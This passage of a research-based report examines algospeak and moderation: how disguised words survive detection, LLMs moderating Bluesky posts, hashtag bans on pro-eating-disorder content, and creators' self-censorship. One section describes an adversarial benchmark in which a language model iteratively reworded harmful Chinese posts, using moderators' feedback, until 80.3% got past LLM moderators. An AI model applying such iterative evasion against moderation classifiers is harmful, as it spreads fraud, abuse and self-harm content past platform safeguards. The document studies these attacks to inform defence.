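The fitted curves for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, show what this means for an evader. For code words, its detection curve has a midpoint of 2.71 and a slope of 1.48, and its comprehension curve has a midpoint of 0.85 and a slope of 5.53. With one code word,

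*U*(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(5.53 × (1 − 0.85))) ≈ 0.30

*D*(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.48 × (1 − 2.71))) ≈ 0.93

The surviving effect is 0.30 × 0.07, or about 2%. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of code words. The last column instead uses a *U* of 1, which is what it would be if every reader already knew the code.

| Code words | Understood (*U*) | Detected (*D*) | Surviving effect | Surviving effect if all readers know the code |
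|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 2.2% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.04% | 26% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 0.39 | almost 0 | 61% |

One code word is barely better than no disguise when readers don't know the code, and a second makes the post nearly useless to them. Three code words get most posts through with their meaning intact if readers know the code. The experiment tests only readers who don't, because the models were given no explanation of each code and had not seen it used before. Its results therefore apply more to strangers who come across a post than to a community with its own vocabulary.

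The exact percentages are unreliable. Fillies and colleagues give GPT-4o mini's detection midpoint for code words as 2.71 in one table and 3.70 in another. With the higher figure and the same slope, the surviving effect at one code word is about 0.5%. They also write that the model recovered 40% of hidden words at that level, but their fitted curve gives 30%. The comprehension midpoints for the Mistral and Alibaba models are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven strategies, which would be a strange coincidence. None of this changes the finding that code words quickly become unintelligible, but the comparison between models needs checking.

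They also use the term "Majority Understandable Modulation", or MUM, for two different levels of disguise, which can mislead. They define it as the level beyond which most readers no longer understand the message, but elsewhere they use it for the level at which most models stop detecting misinformation. An evader wants to stay below the first level and above the second, so the two need separate names.

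The tests also used software in place of human readers, and the software had to produce almost exactly the original word. But someone can understand a paraphrase without guessing which word it replaced. GPT-4o mini's comprehension midpoint for paraphrase was 0.76, lower than for code words, which probably reflects the scoring rule more than real confusion. People may also do better than software with emoji and worse with a sentence in which half the words are misspelled. Only a test with human readers could settle these points, and Fillies and colleagues say one is still needed.

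The code-word result should not be generalized to all algospeak, because other disguises kept more of their meaning. For respellings that form a different real word, the same calculation gives a surviving effect of about 1% with one altered word and 35% with five (*U* = 0.47, *D* = 0.25). The comprehension curve behind the 35% figure fits the data only moderately well, so it is a rough estimate. It still suggests that a determined evader can find disguises that are harder for the models to decode than leetspeak and easier for strangers to understand than code words.

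Fillies and colleagues conclude that platforms would benefit from pushing harmful communication towards more code-like forms, because these are harder for outsiders to follow and take effort to teach. The argument is plausible for misinformation, which needs a wide audience, but much weaker for the private codes that drug dealers use.

### Posts that combine words and pictures

Many posts carry part of their message in an image. In 2020 Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced the Hateful Memes challenge, a test of how well software detects hate speech in memes, whose meaning can depend on the picture and text together. A classifier that reads only the captions will miss hate speech that depends on both, and one that checks the words and picture separately may miss it too. Memes are only a small part of what a platform has to moderate, though, and hate speech is only one of the things its rules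 prohibit.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on real posts under the full rules of Bluesky, a social media platform that makes both its posts and its moderation labels public. They used vision-language models, which take in text and images together, and assembled four sets of 1,000 posts:

- a random sample of the platform's posts
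- posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations
- unlabelled posts that closely resembled those violations
- posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities, where violations should be rare

Two researchers labelled every post by hand, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, compared with 34.6% of the posts that resembled violations but that Bluesky had not labelled. Bluesky's system had therefore missed many posts similar to ones it had caught.

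Bluesky's own system sends images to a commercial classifier and applies fixed thresholds to the scores. For example, it labels an image as self-harm when the relevant score reaches 0.96. Human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats. The models instead received Bluesky's policy as written instructions of about 3,000 words. On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the violations, and 55% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.60. Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, scored 0.52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.41. Bluesky's system scored 0.22 because it found only 12% of the violations, though all its flags were correct.

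F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, but a platform may not. If these rates held for 100,000 ordinary posts, 2,700 would be violations. Gemini would catch about 1,800 and wrongly flag about 1,500 permitted posts, while Bluesky's system would catch about 320 and wrongly flag almost none. Gemini is far more useful if a person reviews each flagged post, but Bluesky's system is easier to defend if software deletes flagged posts immediately. These figures are rough because the 1,000 random posts contained only about 27 violations, so each one changes the recall by nearly four percentage points.

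Given only the names and short descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than the human reviewers did. Adding the specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Replacing the rules with examples of earlier decisions worked about as well for the best models, but it was slower and more expensive.

Speed is another practical limit. Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts with text and images per minute under the full policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, or around 2,600 per minute, so checking every post would take more than 50 such set-ups running continuously. A platform could avoid most of that computation by using a smaller classifier first and sending only doubtful posts to the larger model.

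They also tested two specialised safety classifiers of the kind that developers use as AI filters. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise a fixed list of harms in requests to chatbots and in the chatbots' answers. Mistral's Shieldstral can take any policy as an instruction. The table compares each classifier's results on the random posts with those of a general-purpose model from the same company.

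| Model and rules | Posts flagged | Violations found | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4, Bluesky's rules | 6.7% | 83% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard, its own rules | 11.5% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard, Bluesky's rules | 7.5% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Mistral, Bluesky's rules | 9.7% | 88% | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's rules | 34.2% | 96% | 0.13 |

The two safety models failed in different ways. Llama Guard flagged too many harmless posts and missed half of the violations. It improved when it received Bluesky's rules but remained well behind Llama 4, and Majumdar and colleagues infer that training on a fixed list of harms had made it hard to adapt to other rules. Shieldstral missed almost no violations, but it flagged a third of all posts even though fewer than 3% were unsafe. These results show that a good classifier for one set of rules can be a poor one for another, even when it receives the new rules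 in full. They don't show how well either model does the job it was built for.

The study used ordinary posts that nobody had designed to defeat the models, so the scores measure only how well a model applies a policy to words and pictures together. How often vision-language models miss a blocked phrase that a user has moved into an image remains an open question.

### Fixed tests and users who keep trying

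Almost all of these tests use a fixed set of posts, some containing disguises that real users invented. Such tests don't measure how well a detector works when users adapt and try again after it catches a post.

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as moderators on 5,002 Chinese posts that had got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts included gambling and fraud, pornography, abuse, spam and disguised advertising. Seven leading models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 38.4% of the posts on average. Another language model then reworded the posts for up to 12 rounds in response to the moderators' decisions. By the end, 80.3% of the posts got through with their meaning still recognisable.

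Most of the increase in missed posts came in the early rounds. The order of the models changed little, but they fell further short of a usable filter. GPT-5.5 missed 31.7% of the fixed posts, the lowest rate of the seven models, and 73.1% after rewording. A platform that chose it based on the first figure would badly overestimate how well it performs against persistent users.

When Jian and colleagues gave posts reworded to get past one moderation model to a different model, about half still got through. A platform would therefore catch some of these posts by adding a second, different model, but fewer than it would if the two models' mistakes were unrelated.

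Ordinary retraining barely helped. The researchers trained three smaller models on 5,000 real posts labelled by experts and repeated the test. One model's miss rate fell from 92.2% to 89.1%, while the other two did slightly worse. Gröndahl's classifiers had recovered from leetspeak because they were trained on the same edit they were tested on, whereas these models were trained on past posts and tested on new wording.

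The 80.3% is not a forecast for a real platform. The original posts had already escaped moderation once, so they were harder than average to catch. The software that reworded them also received the moderator's reasons for each decision, in more detail than platforms normally give users. The result depended heavily on which model did the rewording. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model got 73% of posts through and a second got 40%. GPT-5.5 got only 12% through, mostly because it refused the task or toned down the content.

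The test also overstates how well the moderators did, because the software that judged whether a reworded post kept its meaning was stricter than people. In a sample of 438 reworded posts that had got past the moderators, human reviewers recognised the harmful intent in 81%, including many that the software had rejected. Jian and colleagues didn't measure how often the moderators wrongly flagged harmless posts, so the results can't show whether a moderator that took longer to evade was simply blocking more of everything.

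Even a test in which the software revises blocked posts doesn't capture the effort and risk real users face with each attempt. The software lost nothing when a moderator blocked its first 11 versions. It also had to make each post understandable to a reader who had never seen the new wording, which real users don't have to do once a word has spread.

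## What happened when platforms restricted hashtags

Researchers can see how users respond to a blocked hashtag because respelled tags leave a public record. The longest such record covers posts that promote eating disorders as a way of life, which researchers call pro-ED content.

In February 2012, a Huffington Post writer published a widely read article on Tumblr blogs that encouraged extreme thinness by sharing pictures of it, and other outlets criticised Instagram and Pinterest for hosting similar material. By May, all three platforms had announced measures against it, according to *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018), a study of how users got around the restrictions. Each platform began to show a help message to people who searched for certain terms, and Instagram also blocked the results of some searches.

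Blocking a hashtag in this way empties its search page but doesn't delete the posts. Followers can still see them on the accounts that posted them, and the platform can still recommend them. A warning does less, since the searcher can dismiss it and see the results. People who stop using a blocked tag may still be posting the same pictures under another tag, or under none.

### Banned tags and warning tags on Instagram

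*Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), whose title respells a restricted tag, gave the first large count of altered hashtags. The researchers collected about 2.4 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 (the abstract gives 2.5 million) and started from 17 eating-disorder tags that Instagram had restricted. Searches for eight of these returned nothing, and searches for the other nine led to a warning. The researchers found 672 variants of the 17 tags, about 40 for each.

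| | Banned tags | Tags with a warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of tags | 8 | 9 |
| Average change in use | −52% | +22% |
| Tags whose variants had more posts than the original | 4 | 0 |

The bans clearly discouraged people from using the exact words. Use of each of the eight banned tags fell, by between 13% and 78%. Instagram's user base grew many times over in these years, so unless the figures are adjusted for that growth, use per user fell even more. For the same reason, the 22% rise doesn't show that warnings attracted anyone.

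Posts with respelled tags received 30% more likes and 15% more comments than posts with the original tags, and included more tags about self-harm. The respellings also became more complex over time. Chancellor and colleagues described pro-eating-disorder communities as "active and thriving" despite the restrictions, and Wired reported the findings under the headline "Instagram's pro-anorexia ban made the problem worse".

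Variants had 70% fewer posts than the originals on average, which doesn't fit that headline well. If that average and the 30% advantage in likes per post applied to the same tag, its variants would have collected 0.3 × 1.3 = 0.39 times as many total likes as the original, or 61% fewer.

Variants probably came closer to fully replacing the lost posts for some banned tags than for others. Posts under the original tags fell by 52% on average, so variants would need to slightly outnumber the remaining originals, 52 to 48, to restore the old total. Only four of the eight banned tags had more variant posts than originals. This test is crude because the totals appear to combine the years before and after the ban. Originals were plentiful at first, so the totals would understate how much the variants replaced later.

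The way the data were collected biases the results in the other direction. Instagram's interface for outside software returned nothing for a banned tag, so a post with a banned tag could enter the dataset only if it also carried another tag the researchers could search for. This makes the original tags look rarer than they were, but only for the banned tags, because the interface still returned posts for tags with a warning. This gap may explain part of the contrast between four out of eight and none out of nine. The 52% fall could also partly reflect a change in how people combined tags.

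Some of the 672 variants were probably not attempts at evasion. The list includes ordinary inflections and foreign words, which people would have used even if no tags had been restricted. Tags with a warning also had variants, even though people could still search for the original tags.

It is also unclear who used the variants. If people had moved from a banned tag to its respellings, the same accounts should appear under both, but for most tags the overlap was small. Some users may have opened new accounts, and others may have arrived later and learned only the new spelling. The small overlap is consistent with either explanation.

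A change in who posts could produce the extra likes even if nobody's behaviour became more extreme. Suppose 1,000 people each publish one post under a tag. The 800 casual users get 37 likes each and the 200 committed users get 52, for an average of 40. After a ban, the casual users give up and the committed ones switch to a variant. The average under the variant is 52 likes, 30% higher than before, but total likes have fallen from 40,000 to 10,400. If the committed users were also the ones who added self-harm tags, a larger share of posts would carry those tags too.

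None of this rules out the more worrying possibility that a smaller, hidden group encourages its members to go further. The study didn't compare the restricted tags with similar tags that Instagram left alone, and Chancellor and colleagues don't claim that the restrictions caused the differences they found. Instagram also chose which tags to ban and which to label, presumably based on how harmful it considered them, so comparing the table's two columns is not a fair test of bans against warnings.

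The earlier formula for net reduction requires the number of blocked posts that reappear. These totals don't include that number, because nothing links a variant post to a post its author would otherwise have made. The data do show that a ban can halve the use of a word while a persistent minority develops substitutes for it, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people still saw the pictures.

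### Posts without hashtags

A dataset built from hashtags also leaves out people who stop using them. Gerrard looked for these people in other ways. On Instagram she searched for accounts instead of tags, because the platform blocked certain words in hashtag searches but at the time still showed accounts with those words in their names or profiles. She found 96 accounts related to eating disorders, 74 of them public, and coded 1,612 of their posts by hand. On Tumblr she followed topics related to eating disorders, looked at the blogs the platform recommended, and coded 20 posts from each of 50 users.

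Only 35% of the Instagram posts (561) and 22% of the Tumblr posts (218 of 1,000) had a hashtag. Across both platforms, 70% of the posts had none, so blocking hashtags would not have affected them and counting variant tags would have missed them.

Gerrard attributes this largely to caution about moderation. The profiles offer some support for that, as users assured outsiders that they weren't promoting anything or announced a back-up account in case the platform closed the main one. But many people omit hashtags for reasons unrelated to filters, and the study has no figures from before 2012 or from accounts on other subjects. She also found the accounts through their profiles and recommendations, which may over-represent people who don't rely on tags. The 70% figure shows how much a hashtag filter can miss, but not how many of those posts would have had tags without the filter.

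Members recognised each other by other signs, including abbreviations in their profiles, shared games and a particular style of photograph. Some of the same vocabulary appears on ordinary fitness accounts, and a moderator may have only a few seconds to decide. Gerrard took a long time to learn the signs and accepted that she might sometimes misread them. She often found posts that encouraged illness in the same feeds as posts about recovery. Stricter enforcement would therefore risk removing supportive posts along with harmful ones. Mistaken removals also affect people who post to raise awareness.

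Moreno and colleagues, whose 2016 study Gerrard cites, also found deliberately ambiguous self-harm tags on Instagram. These tags are as hard to block as other everyday words with hidden meanings.

The platforms themselves distributed much of the material. Gerrard posted nothing and followed no individual users, but after she browsed and saved pro-ED posts, Instagram suggested more of them on its Explore page. Pinterest emailed her similar pictures almost daily. When she followed the topic of bulimia on Tumblr, the site displayed an automated message directly beneath its help message, telling her that "all the best things about bulimia" would appear on her dashboard.

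She concludes that hashtag bans mainly protect curious newcomers, who still depend on search, and do little for people already inside these networks. If she is right, it would be better to judge a ban by how many new people find the material than by how much established users post. Neither her study nor Chancellor's recorded how many new people found it.

### TikTok's block on #SkinnyTok

In 2025, TikTok blocked search results for #SkinnyTok. Videos with the tag presented extreme thinness as an ideal, and some offered a "mindset" to go with it, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the German youth-protection body jugendschutz.net. *France forces TikTok to ban #SkinnyTok but harmful content still persists* (Khatsenkova, 2025) reported that the French government had pressed TikTok to act. TikTok confirmed the block on 3 June, though The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after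 European regulators raise concerns* (2025) notes that it didn't say when the block began.

TikTok said it blocked searches for the hashtag "skinnytok" because it "has become linked to unhealthy weight loss content". Anyone who searched for it would now see mental health resources instead, according to BBC's *TikTok blocks searches for extreme thinness 'skinnytok' hashtag*. The Independent reported that almost half a million videos were under the tag when the block took effect. The measure TikTok announced was to block searches for the tag, which is a smaller step than removing the videos.

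Similar videos remained easy to find. Experts told Khatsenkova this in the week of the announcement, and The Independent reported the same a month later. Little's *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole* (January 2026) described a test account at the campaign group Media Matters to which TikTok still recommended pro-eating-disorder videos. A year after the block, Kurier's *SkinnyTok* (2026) reported that other hashtags still led to problematic posts. An opinion piece in *Marie Claire* said that TikTok's search bar had suggested a misspelling of the blocked tag, and that the misspelling led to weight-loss videos.

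None of these reports gives the number of videos before and after the block. Even if 90% of half a million videos had gone, a journalist looking for such material would still find plenty. The reports show that the block was incomplete, but not that other tags replaced everything #SkinnyTok had carried, or that newcomers were as likely to come across such material as before.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count, because many of the videos belong to wider genres such as "What I eat in a day", in which one creator shows a balanced diet and another a dangerous one. Brooke Erin Duffy, who studies social media at Cornell University, called these "gray zones" in *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists*, a 2025 story by the US public broadcaster NPR, republished by Michigan Public. A tag on such a video can be accurate and harmless in itself, so the creator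 doesn't need to disguise anything.

*A novel hashtag density method* offers one way to measure what replaces a blocked tag. Three research assistants used TikTok's search and related-tag features to list hashtags that might lead to content about suicide and self-injury. The researchers then calculated the percentage of each tag's top videos that mentioned or contained such content. Measuring eating-disorder tags this way just before June 2025 and again afterwards would have shown whether that percentage rose under neighbouring tags, though it would have missed videos with no tag.

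Other studies look at the feed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) estimated that TikTok's eating-disorder community drew more than 13.2 billion views, well before #SkinnyTok became a public issue. In late 2026 the group, by then called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested what TikTok recommends to boys interested in "looksmaxxing", the pursuit of a better appearance, sometimes by extreme means. Using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys, the researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building.

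The test used six accounts and covered 6,781 posts, according to *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos to Fake 13-Year-Old Accounts Within Minutes* (Faisal, 2026). By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules, according to the group's campaign page, *Protect Kids from Online Harm*. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety about their bodies, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

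Amnesty International had reported a similar result a year earlier in *France TikTok still steering vulnerable children and young people*. Its test accounts, which posed as French teenagers, reached videos that romanticised suicide within three to four hours of engaging with the feed. Both organisations campaign for stricter regulation, and their test accounts behaved more single-mindedly than most teenagers would. The "19 times" figure also depends on how few such videos the accounts received at first. These tests aren't a follow-up to the #SkinnyTok block, since they covered different content and different users. But they do show that people can reach dangerous material on TikTok without typing a search term, and blocking a hashtag doesn't protect them from that.

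### Videos whose meaning changes

A text filter has little to detect when a video spreads its message across images, music and text. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek and colleagues, 2026) describes a clip of an empty bowl, set to a slow song about wanting a perfect body, with a single everyday word on the screen and an innocent-looking hashtag. Each element is harmless on its own, but insiders understand what the combination means.

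The associations also change with popular culture. Pictures of Korean pop stars were uncommon in pro-ED posts before the early 2020s but have since become frequent, because fans know that management agencies hold the stars to strict weight limits. A classifier trained on older videos would not have learned this association, and one that relied on it too heavily would flag many ordinary fans.

Shaveet and colleagues propose collecting and labelling videos continuously, updating the inclusion criteria as the signals change. People recovering from an eating disorder who keep seeing this material in their feeds would explain the current references, and clinicians would judge whether the meaning promotes a harmful behaviour. The contributors would submit videos from within the apps they already use. Software would then transcribe the sound, read any on-screen text and identify objects, and human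 annotators would check the results.

The proposal addresses a weakness of retraining. Training on past posts barely helped Jian and colleagues' models against new wording, and academic work on pro-ED posts can take more than one or two years to be published. A dataset updated every few weeks would shorten the period in which a new signal works, but would not eliminate it, because somebody has to notice the signal first.

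The plan is still only a proposal. The group has built a small labelled set of TikTok videos from a single year and is developing a prototype for regular collection, but it hasn't reported how much fresher data improves a classifier. A useful test would train one classifier on last year's videos and another on last month's, then compare their misses and false positives on this month's. The plan also relies on people in recovery to keep examining material that may hurt them, and making videos easy to submit may not reduce that exposure.

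### Bans, warnings, help and recommendations compared

Search bans and search warnings affect the same people, those who search for the term. In the Instagram data, use of the banned tags fell and use of the labelled ones didn't, which supports bans if the goal is to reduce use of a particular tag. Warnings look better if the goal is to avoid driving users towards respellings, since no labelled tag had more posts under its variants than under the original. A platform might reasonably care more about reducing use when a tag exists only to promote starvation, and more about avoiding respellings when the tag is a general term that people in recovery also use. Both conclusions are tentative because of the problems with the data.

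Links to help, by contrast, are meant to change what a person does next. Tumblr's message pointed searchers to an anonymous support community but left the results just below it, so people could scroll past. TikTok removed the results for #SkinnyTok and sent searchers to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, a charity. TikTok's design is harder to ignore, though a searcher can still try another word. The company's statement to NPR doesn't include the number of people who contacted the charity, which would be a better measure of the redirect than the number of blocked searches. People who never search for the term won't see the message.

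A warning attached to a post can reach people who find the post through recommendations. In June 2026, a note under an influencer's Instagram photo said that the photo showed an extremely thin body type that might not be realistic or healthy for most people. Kurier attributes the note to the platform but also calls it a community note, the name Instagram's parent company uses for notes written by users. One commenter welcomed the note, but that doesn't show that it changed how anyone felt about the photo. Applying such notes widely would also be uncomfortable, because each one comments publicly on a particular person's body.

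Another possible response is to add posts that promote a healthier view of the body. Amanda Raffoul, who researches eating disorders at the University of Toronto, told NPR that body-positive posts don't necessarily counteract harmful ones and tend to leave a weaker impression. Adding more of them is therefore probably not a good substitute for showing vulnerable people fewer harmful posts.

The first argument for changing recommendations is that, in one study, people with eating disorders were much more likely than others to receive dieting videos but only slightly more likely to engage actively with them. *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a research review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), summarises that study, in which Griffiths and colleagues analysed more than a million videos from donated TikTok histories. For explicitly pro-ED videos, Shaveet and colleagues put the difference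 at over 4,000%, or more than 41 times as many. This ratio can be very large even if such videos are a small part of anyone's feed.

Griffiths and colleagues suspect a feedback loop. TikTok's system learns from how long someone watches as well as from what they like, so a person who stares at an upsetting video without pressing anything may be shown more like it. In interviews for Parnell and colleagues' *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, young people with eating disorders similarly described watching one video and then struggling to escape others like it.

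In an experiment reported in *#ForYou?* (Blackburn and Hogg, 2024), brief exposure to pro-anorexia TikTok videos lowered young women's satisfaction with their bodies. In their review, Griffiths and colleagues found few studies that followed TikTok users over time, and those had serious limitations, so it remains unclear whether months of exposure make an eating disorder worse.

The best controlled evidence on changing a feed comes from a study on a different subject. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran automated TikTok accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts so that the copies started with similar feeds, then had the copies behave differently for 200 videos.

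In a first test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them had feeds with 30.5% cooking content. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped the videos and 4.75% for accounts that watched them and then pressed the "Not Interested" button. The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of a new account. Across the 15 main runs, the button usually worked better than skipping, though the difference wasn't significant in five of them. TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many users may never find it.

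The improvement was often temporary. When accounts that had been skipping videos began to watch them again, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. It returned less often after accounts had used "Not Interested". Some return is expected, because watching again suggests renewed interest. But someone recovering from an eating disorder may watch for a few minutes in a lapse and not want TikTok to recommend more videos because of it.

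Kaplan and colleagues didn't test eating-disorder videos, and Griffiths and colleagues caution that nobody has yet validated the button, or similar controls, for people with these illnesses. The button also leaves the most vulnerable viewers to do the filtering, one upsetting video at a time. TikTok can spare them that work, since it can already keep a video out of the For You feed while leaving it on its author's account. But it first has to recognise the video, even when the caption contains no suspicious word.

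## Who changes their wording, and why

Instagram and TikTok restricted eating-disorder hashtags because they considered the posts harmful. But many people who disguise their wording, including sex educators, news broadcasters and people who talk about books, are posting things the rules allow. They expect a filter to wrongly flag their posts. Some say they have already had posts removed this way. Others may be avoiding restrictions that don't exist.

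### Creators who expect mistakes

Klug and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada in June and July 2022. The creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and most had received at least one notice that a video broke TikTok's rules, such as those on bullying, dangerous acts or nudity. They said all of these videos were harmless. A queer creator who used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense kept losing videos for hate speech. A creator who talked about books disguised the word "murder" even when the murder was fictional. Another, who taught viewers about sexual assault, said TikTok had flagged a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment".

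Five of the 19 also suspected shadowbanning, in which a platform hides a user's posts without saying so. Three others thought creators sometimes blame a hidden restriction when a video is simply unpopular, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". Six resented having to use algospeak. A sex educator complained of spending more time dodging the filter than making useful videos.

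These interviews are good evidence of why people use algospeak, but not of how many do. The researchers chose creators who had already used it, and only 19 of the 198 they contacted took part. The researchers also couldn't check what the creators said against TikTok's records. One creator estimated that algospeak works 90% of the time, but had no way of knowing what would have happened to the same videos in plain wording.

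Calhoun and Fawcett compare the altered words on TikTok to an avoidance register, the alternative expressions people use when custom forbids the ordinary ones. Creators most often replaced words about race, gender and sex. In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun told Yates that many of the examples came from Black, transgender and queer creators, and that people from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression. She also noted that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation that could show whether these groups actually lose more posts.

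Users keep some altered words for reasons other than fear of a filter. TikTok's text-to-speech voice once misread "le$bean", a disguised spelling of "lesbian", as "le dollar bean". A lesbian couple's video made the mistake popular, and other lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves. A count of evasion that includes this phrase is therefore partly a count of people joking or showing that they belong to a group.

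Creators also change their wording to protect their income. Hughes and colleagues point out that many live off their audience and would struggle to rebuild it after a ban, so they also avoid words close to the ones they think are forbidden. Disguising a word can make sense even for someone who doubts that it is restricted. If a video earns $200 and its creator thinks that writing one word plainly adds a one-in-500 chance of losing all of it, the expected loss is 40 cents, and changing a letter takes a second.

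Institutions also change their wording to avoid moderation. Erika Marzano, who works on audience development at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags Deutsche Welle's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. It avoids code words because they may make sense in only one language or group, and the broadcaster works in 32 languages.

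### A wrongful removal on the record

Outsiders can rarely check such stories, because the platform holds the evidence. An exception is *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. It concerns two Instagram posts by users in the United States, from Eating Disorders Awareness Week in 2023 and 2025. In the first, a user described their eating disorder and thanked people for their support. In the second, a mental health professional gave advice on how to talk about someone who looks underweight and, in one image, told readers not to guess anyone's clothing size.

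Meta's automated systems flagged that image in February 2025, the day after the post went up. In March they flagged the other post, which had been on Instagram for more than two years. Human reviewers then decided that both broke the rules on eating disorders. Meta took down the older post and the image from the newer one. It also gave the mental health professional a severe strike and barred them from live video and advertising for 30 days.

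Both users appealed. In each case a reviewer found the post harmless, but a second reviewer couldn't complete the check because the images wouldn't load in Meta's software. Meta left both posts down and restored them only after the Board took up the cases.

The automated system made the first mistake, but people repeated it and a software fault then helped keep it in place. Better recognition of disguised words would not have fixed any of this, since neither user had disguised anything. Both had added well-known awareness hashtags. After an experience like this, a user could easily conclude that plain wording is risky.

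Two cases that the Board selected can't show how common such mistakes are. Meta answered none of the Board's 14 questions about the rules and how it enforces them. The Board also analysed a sample of more than 18,000 Instagram posts about eating-disorder awareness and recovery from 2023 to 2025. The number of posts jumped during each awareness week, so a filter that misclassifies posts on this subject will probably make most of its mistakes when the most people are trying to help. But the sample covered only posts that were still visible, so it can't show how many Meta removed. The Board asked Meta to disclose what it does to prevent wrongful removals in these periods, and suggested measures such as faster appeals.

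### Belief without personal experience

People can believe that a filter is hiding their subject without ever having lost a post. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. Only 12.8% said TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14.1% said it had suppressed something. The second figure probably includes some videos that were merely unpopular, because the questionnaire gave very low view counts as an example of suppression.

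On average, respondents agreed that TikTok's algorithm censors at least some posts about minority experiences, social justice and sex education, although they didn't think the published rules forbid these subjects. People who believe this have a reason to disguise even posts they think the rules allow, but Ungless and colleagues didn't report whether respondents did so.

The researchers found no clear link between people's own experiences of moderation and their beliefs about it. Bisexual respondents, for example, were more convinced than straight ones that TikTok censors erotic content (average agreement was 4.02 against 3.70 on a five-point scale), but they were no more likely to have posted such content or to report losing it. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the belief comes from other people's reports or from wider experience of how society treats queer sexuality. The difference is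 modest, and with so many comparisons in one exploratory survey, some will look significant by chance.

The survey gives some support to complaints of unequal treatment. Disabled respondents were more likely to report removals and suppression, even among people who had posted on controversial topics. Other results fit the complaints less well. For example, straight men reported removals more often than straight women did. Identity explained little of the variation overall (R² was about 0.05), and nobody checked whether the removed posts had broken a rule.

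### Altered captions in Chinese film videos

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) has the largest count of altered words. It covers 200,913 film recaps from 96 Chinese-language YouTube channels. In these videos, a narrator retells a film's plot over clips from it. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with many more followers there, so their creators probably wrote the captions with Douyin in mind.

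Zhao used software to read the captions embedded in the picture, then had GPT-4o look for words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters. In one film about elves, the caption kept the first character of "elf" and replaced the second with an L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand and ended up with 2,067 altered terms. Zhao didn't count emoji, code words or omitted words, so the results understate how much algospeak the videos contained.

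About four in five channels altered at least one word, and 15.1% of videos contained an altered word. The exact figure given for channels, 79.8%, can't be a share of exactly 96 channels, since 76 would be 79.2% and 77 would be 80.2%. Only about 30% of channels altered more than a tenth of the dictionary words they used.

The table gives the results for nine of the 15 topics. The last column is the share of all uses of the topic's words, plain or altered, that were altered.

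| Topic | Altered uses | Share altered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.18% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.10% |

Across all 15 topics, creators altered these words in about 90,000 of 3.3 million uses, or 2.7%. Even words about killing appeared in their normal form more than nine times out of ten. Creators evidently don't agree on which words are dangerous, or don't think the danger is worth avoiding every time.

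The altered uses of "most" and "first" show how people can apply a real rule beyond its purpose. Chinese law forbids advertisers to make absolute claims, such as calling a product "the best", and regulators have penalised many online merchants for it. But creators also alter these words when they aren't advertising, such as when a narrator describes the first murder in a thriller. Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, has said that the platform's restrictions on wording apply to e-commerce and not to ordinary users. He also dismissed the idea that people need a substitute for the word "money", calling such terms "just rumors being spread around", but creators in the sample altered words about money 2,677 times.

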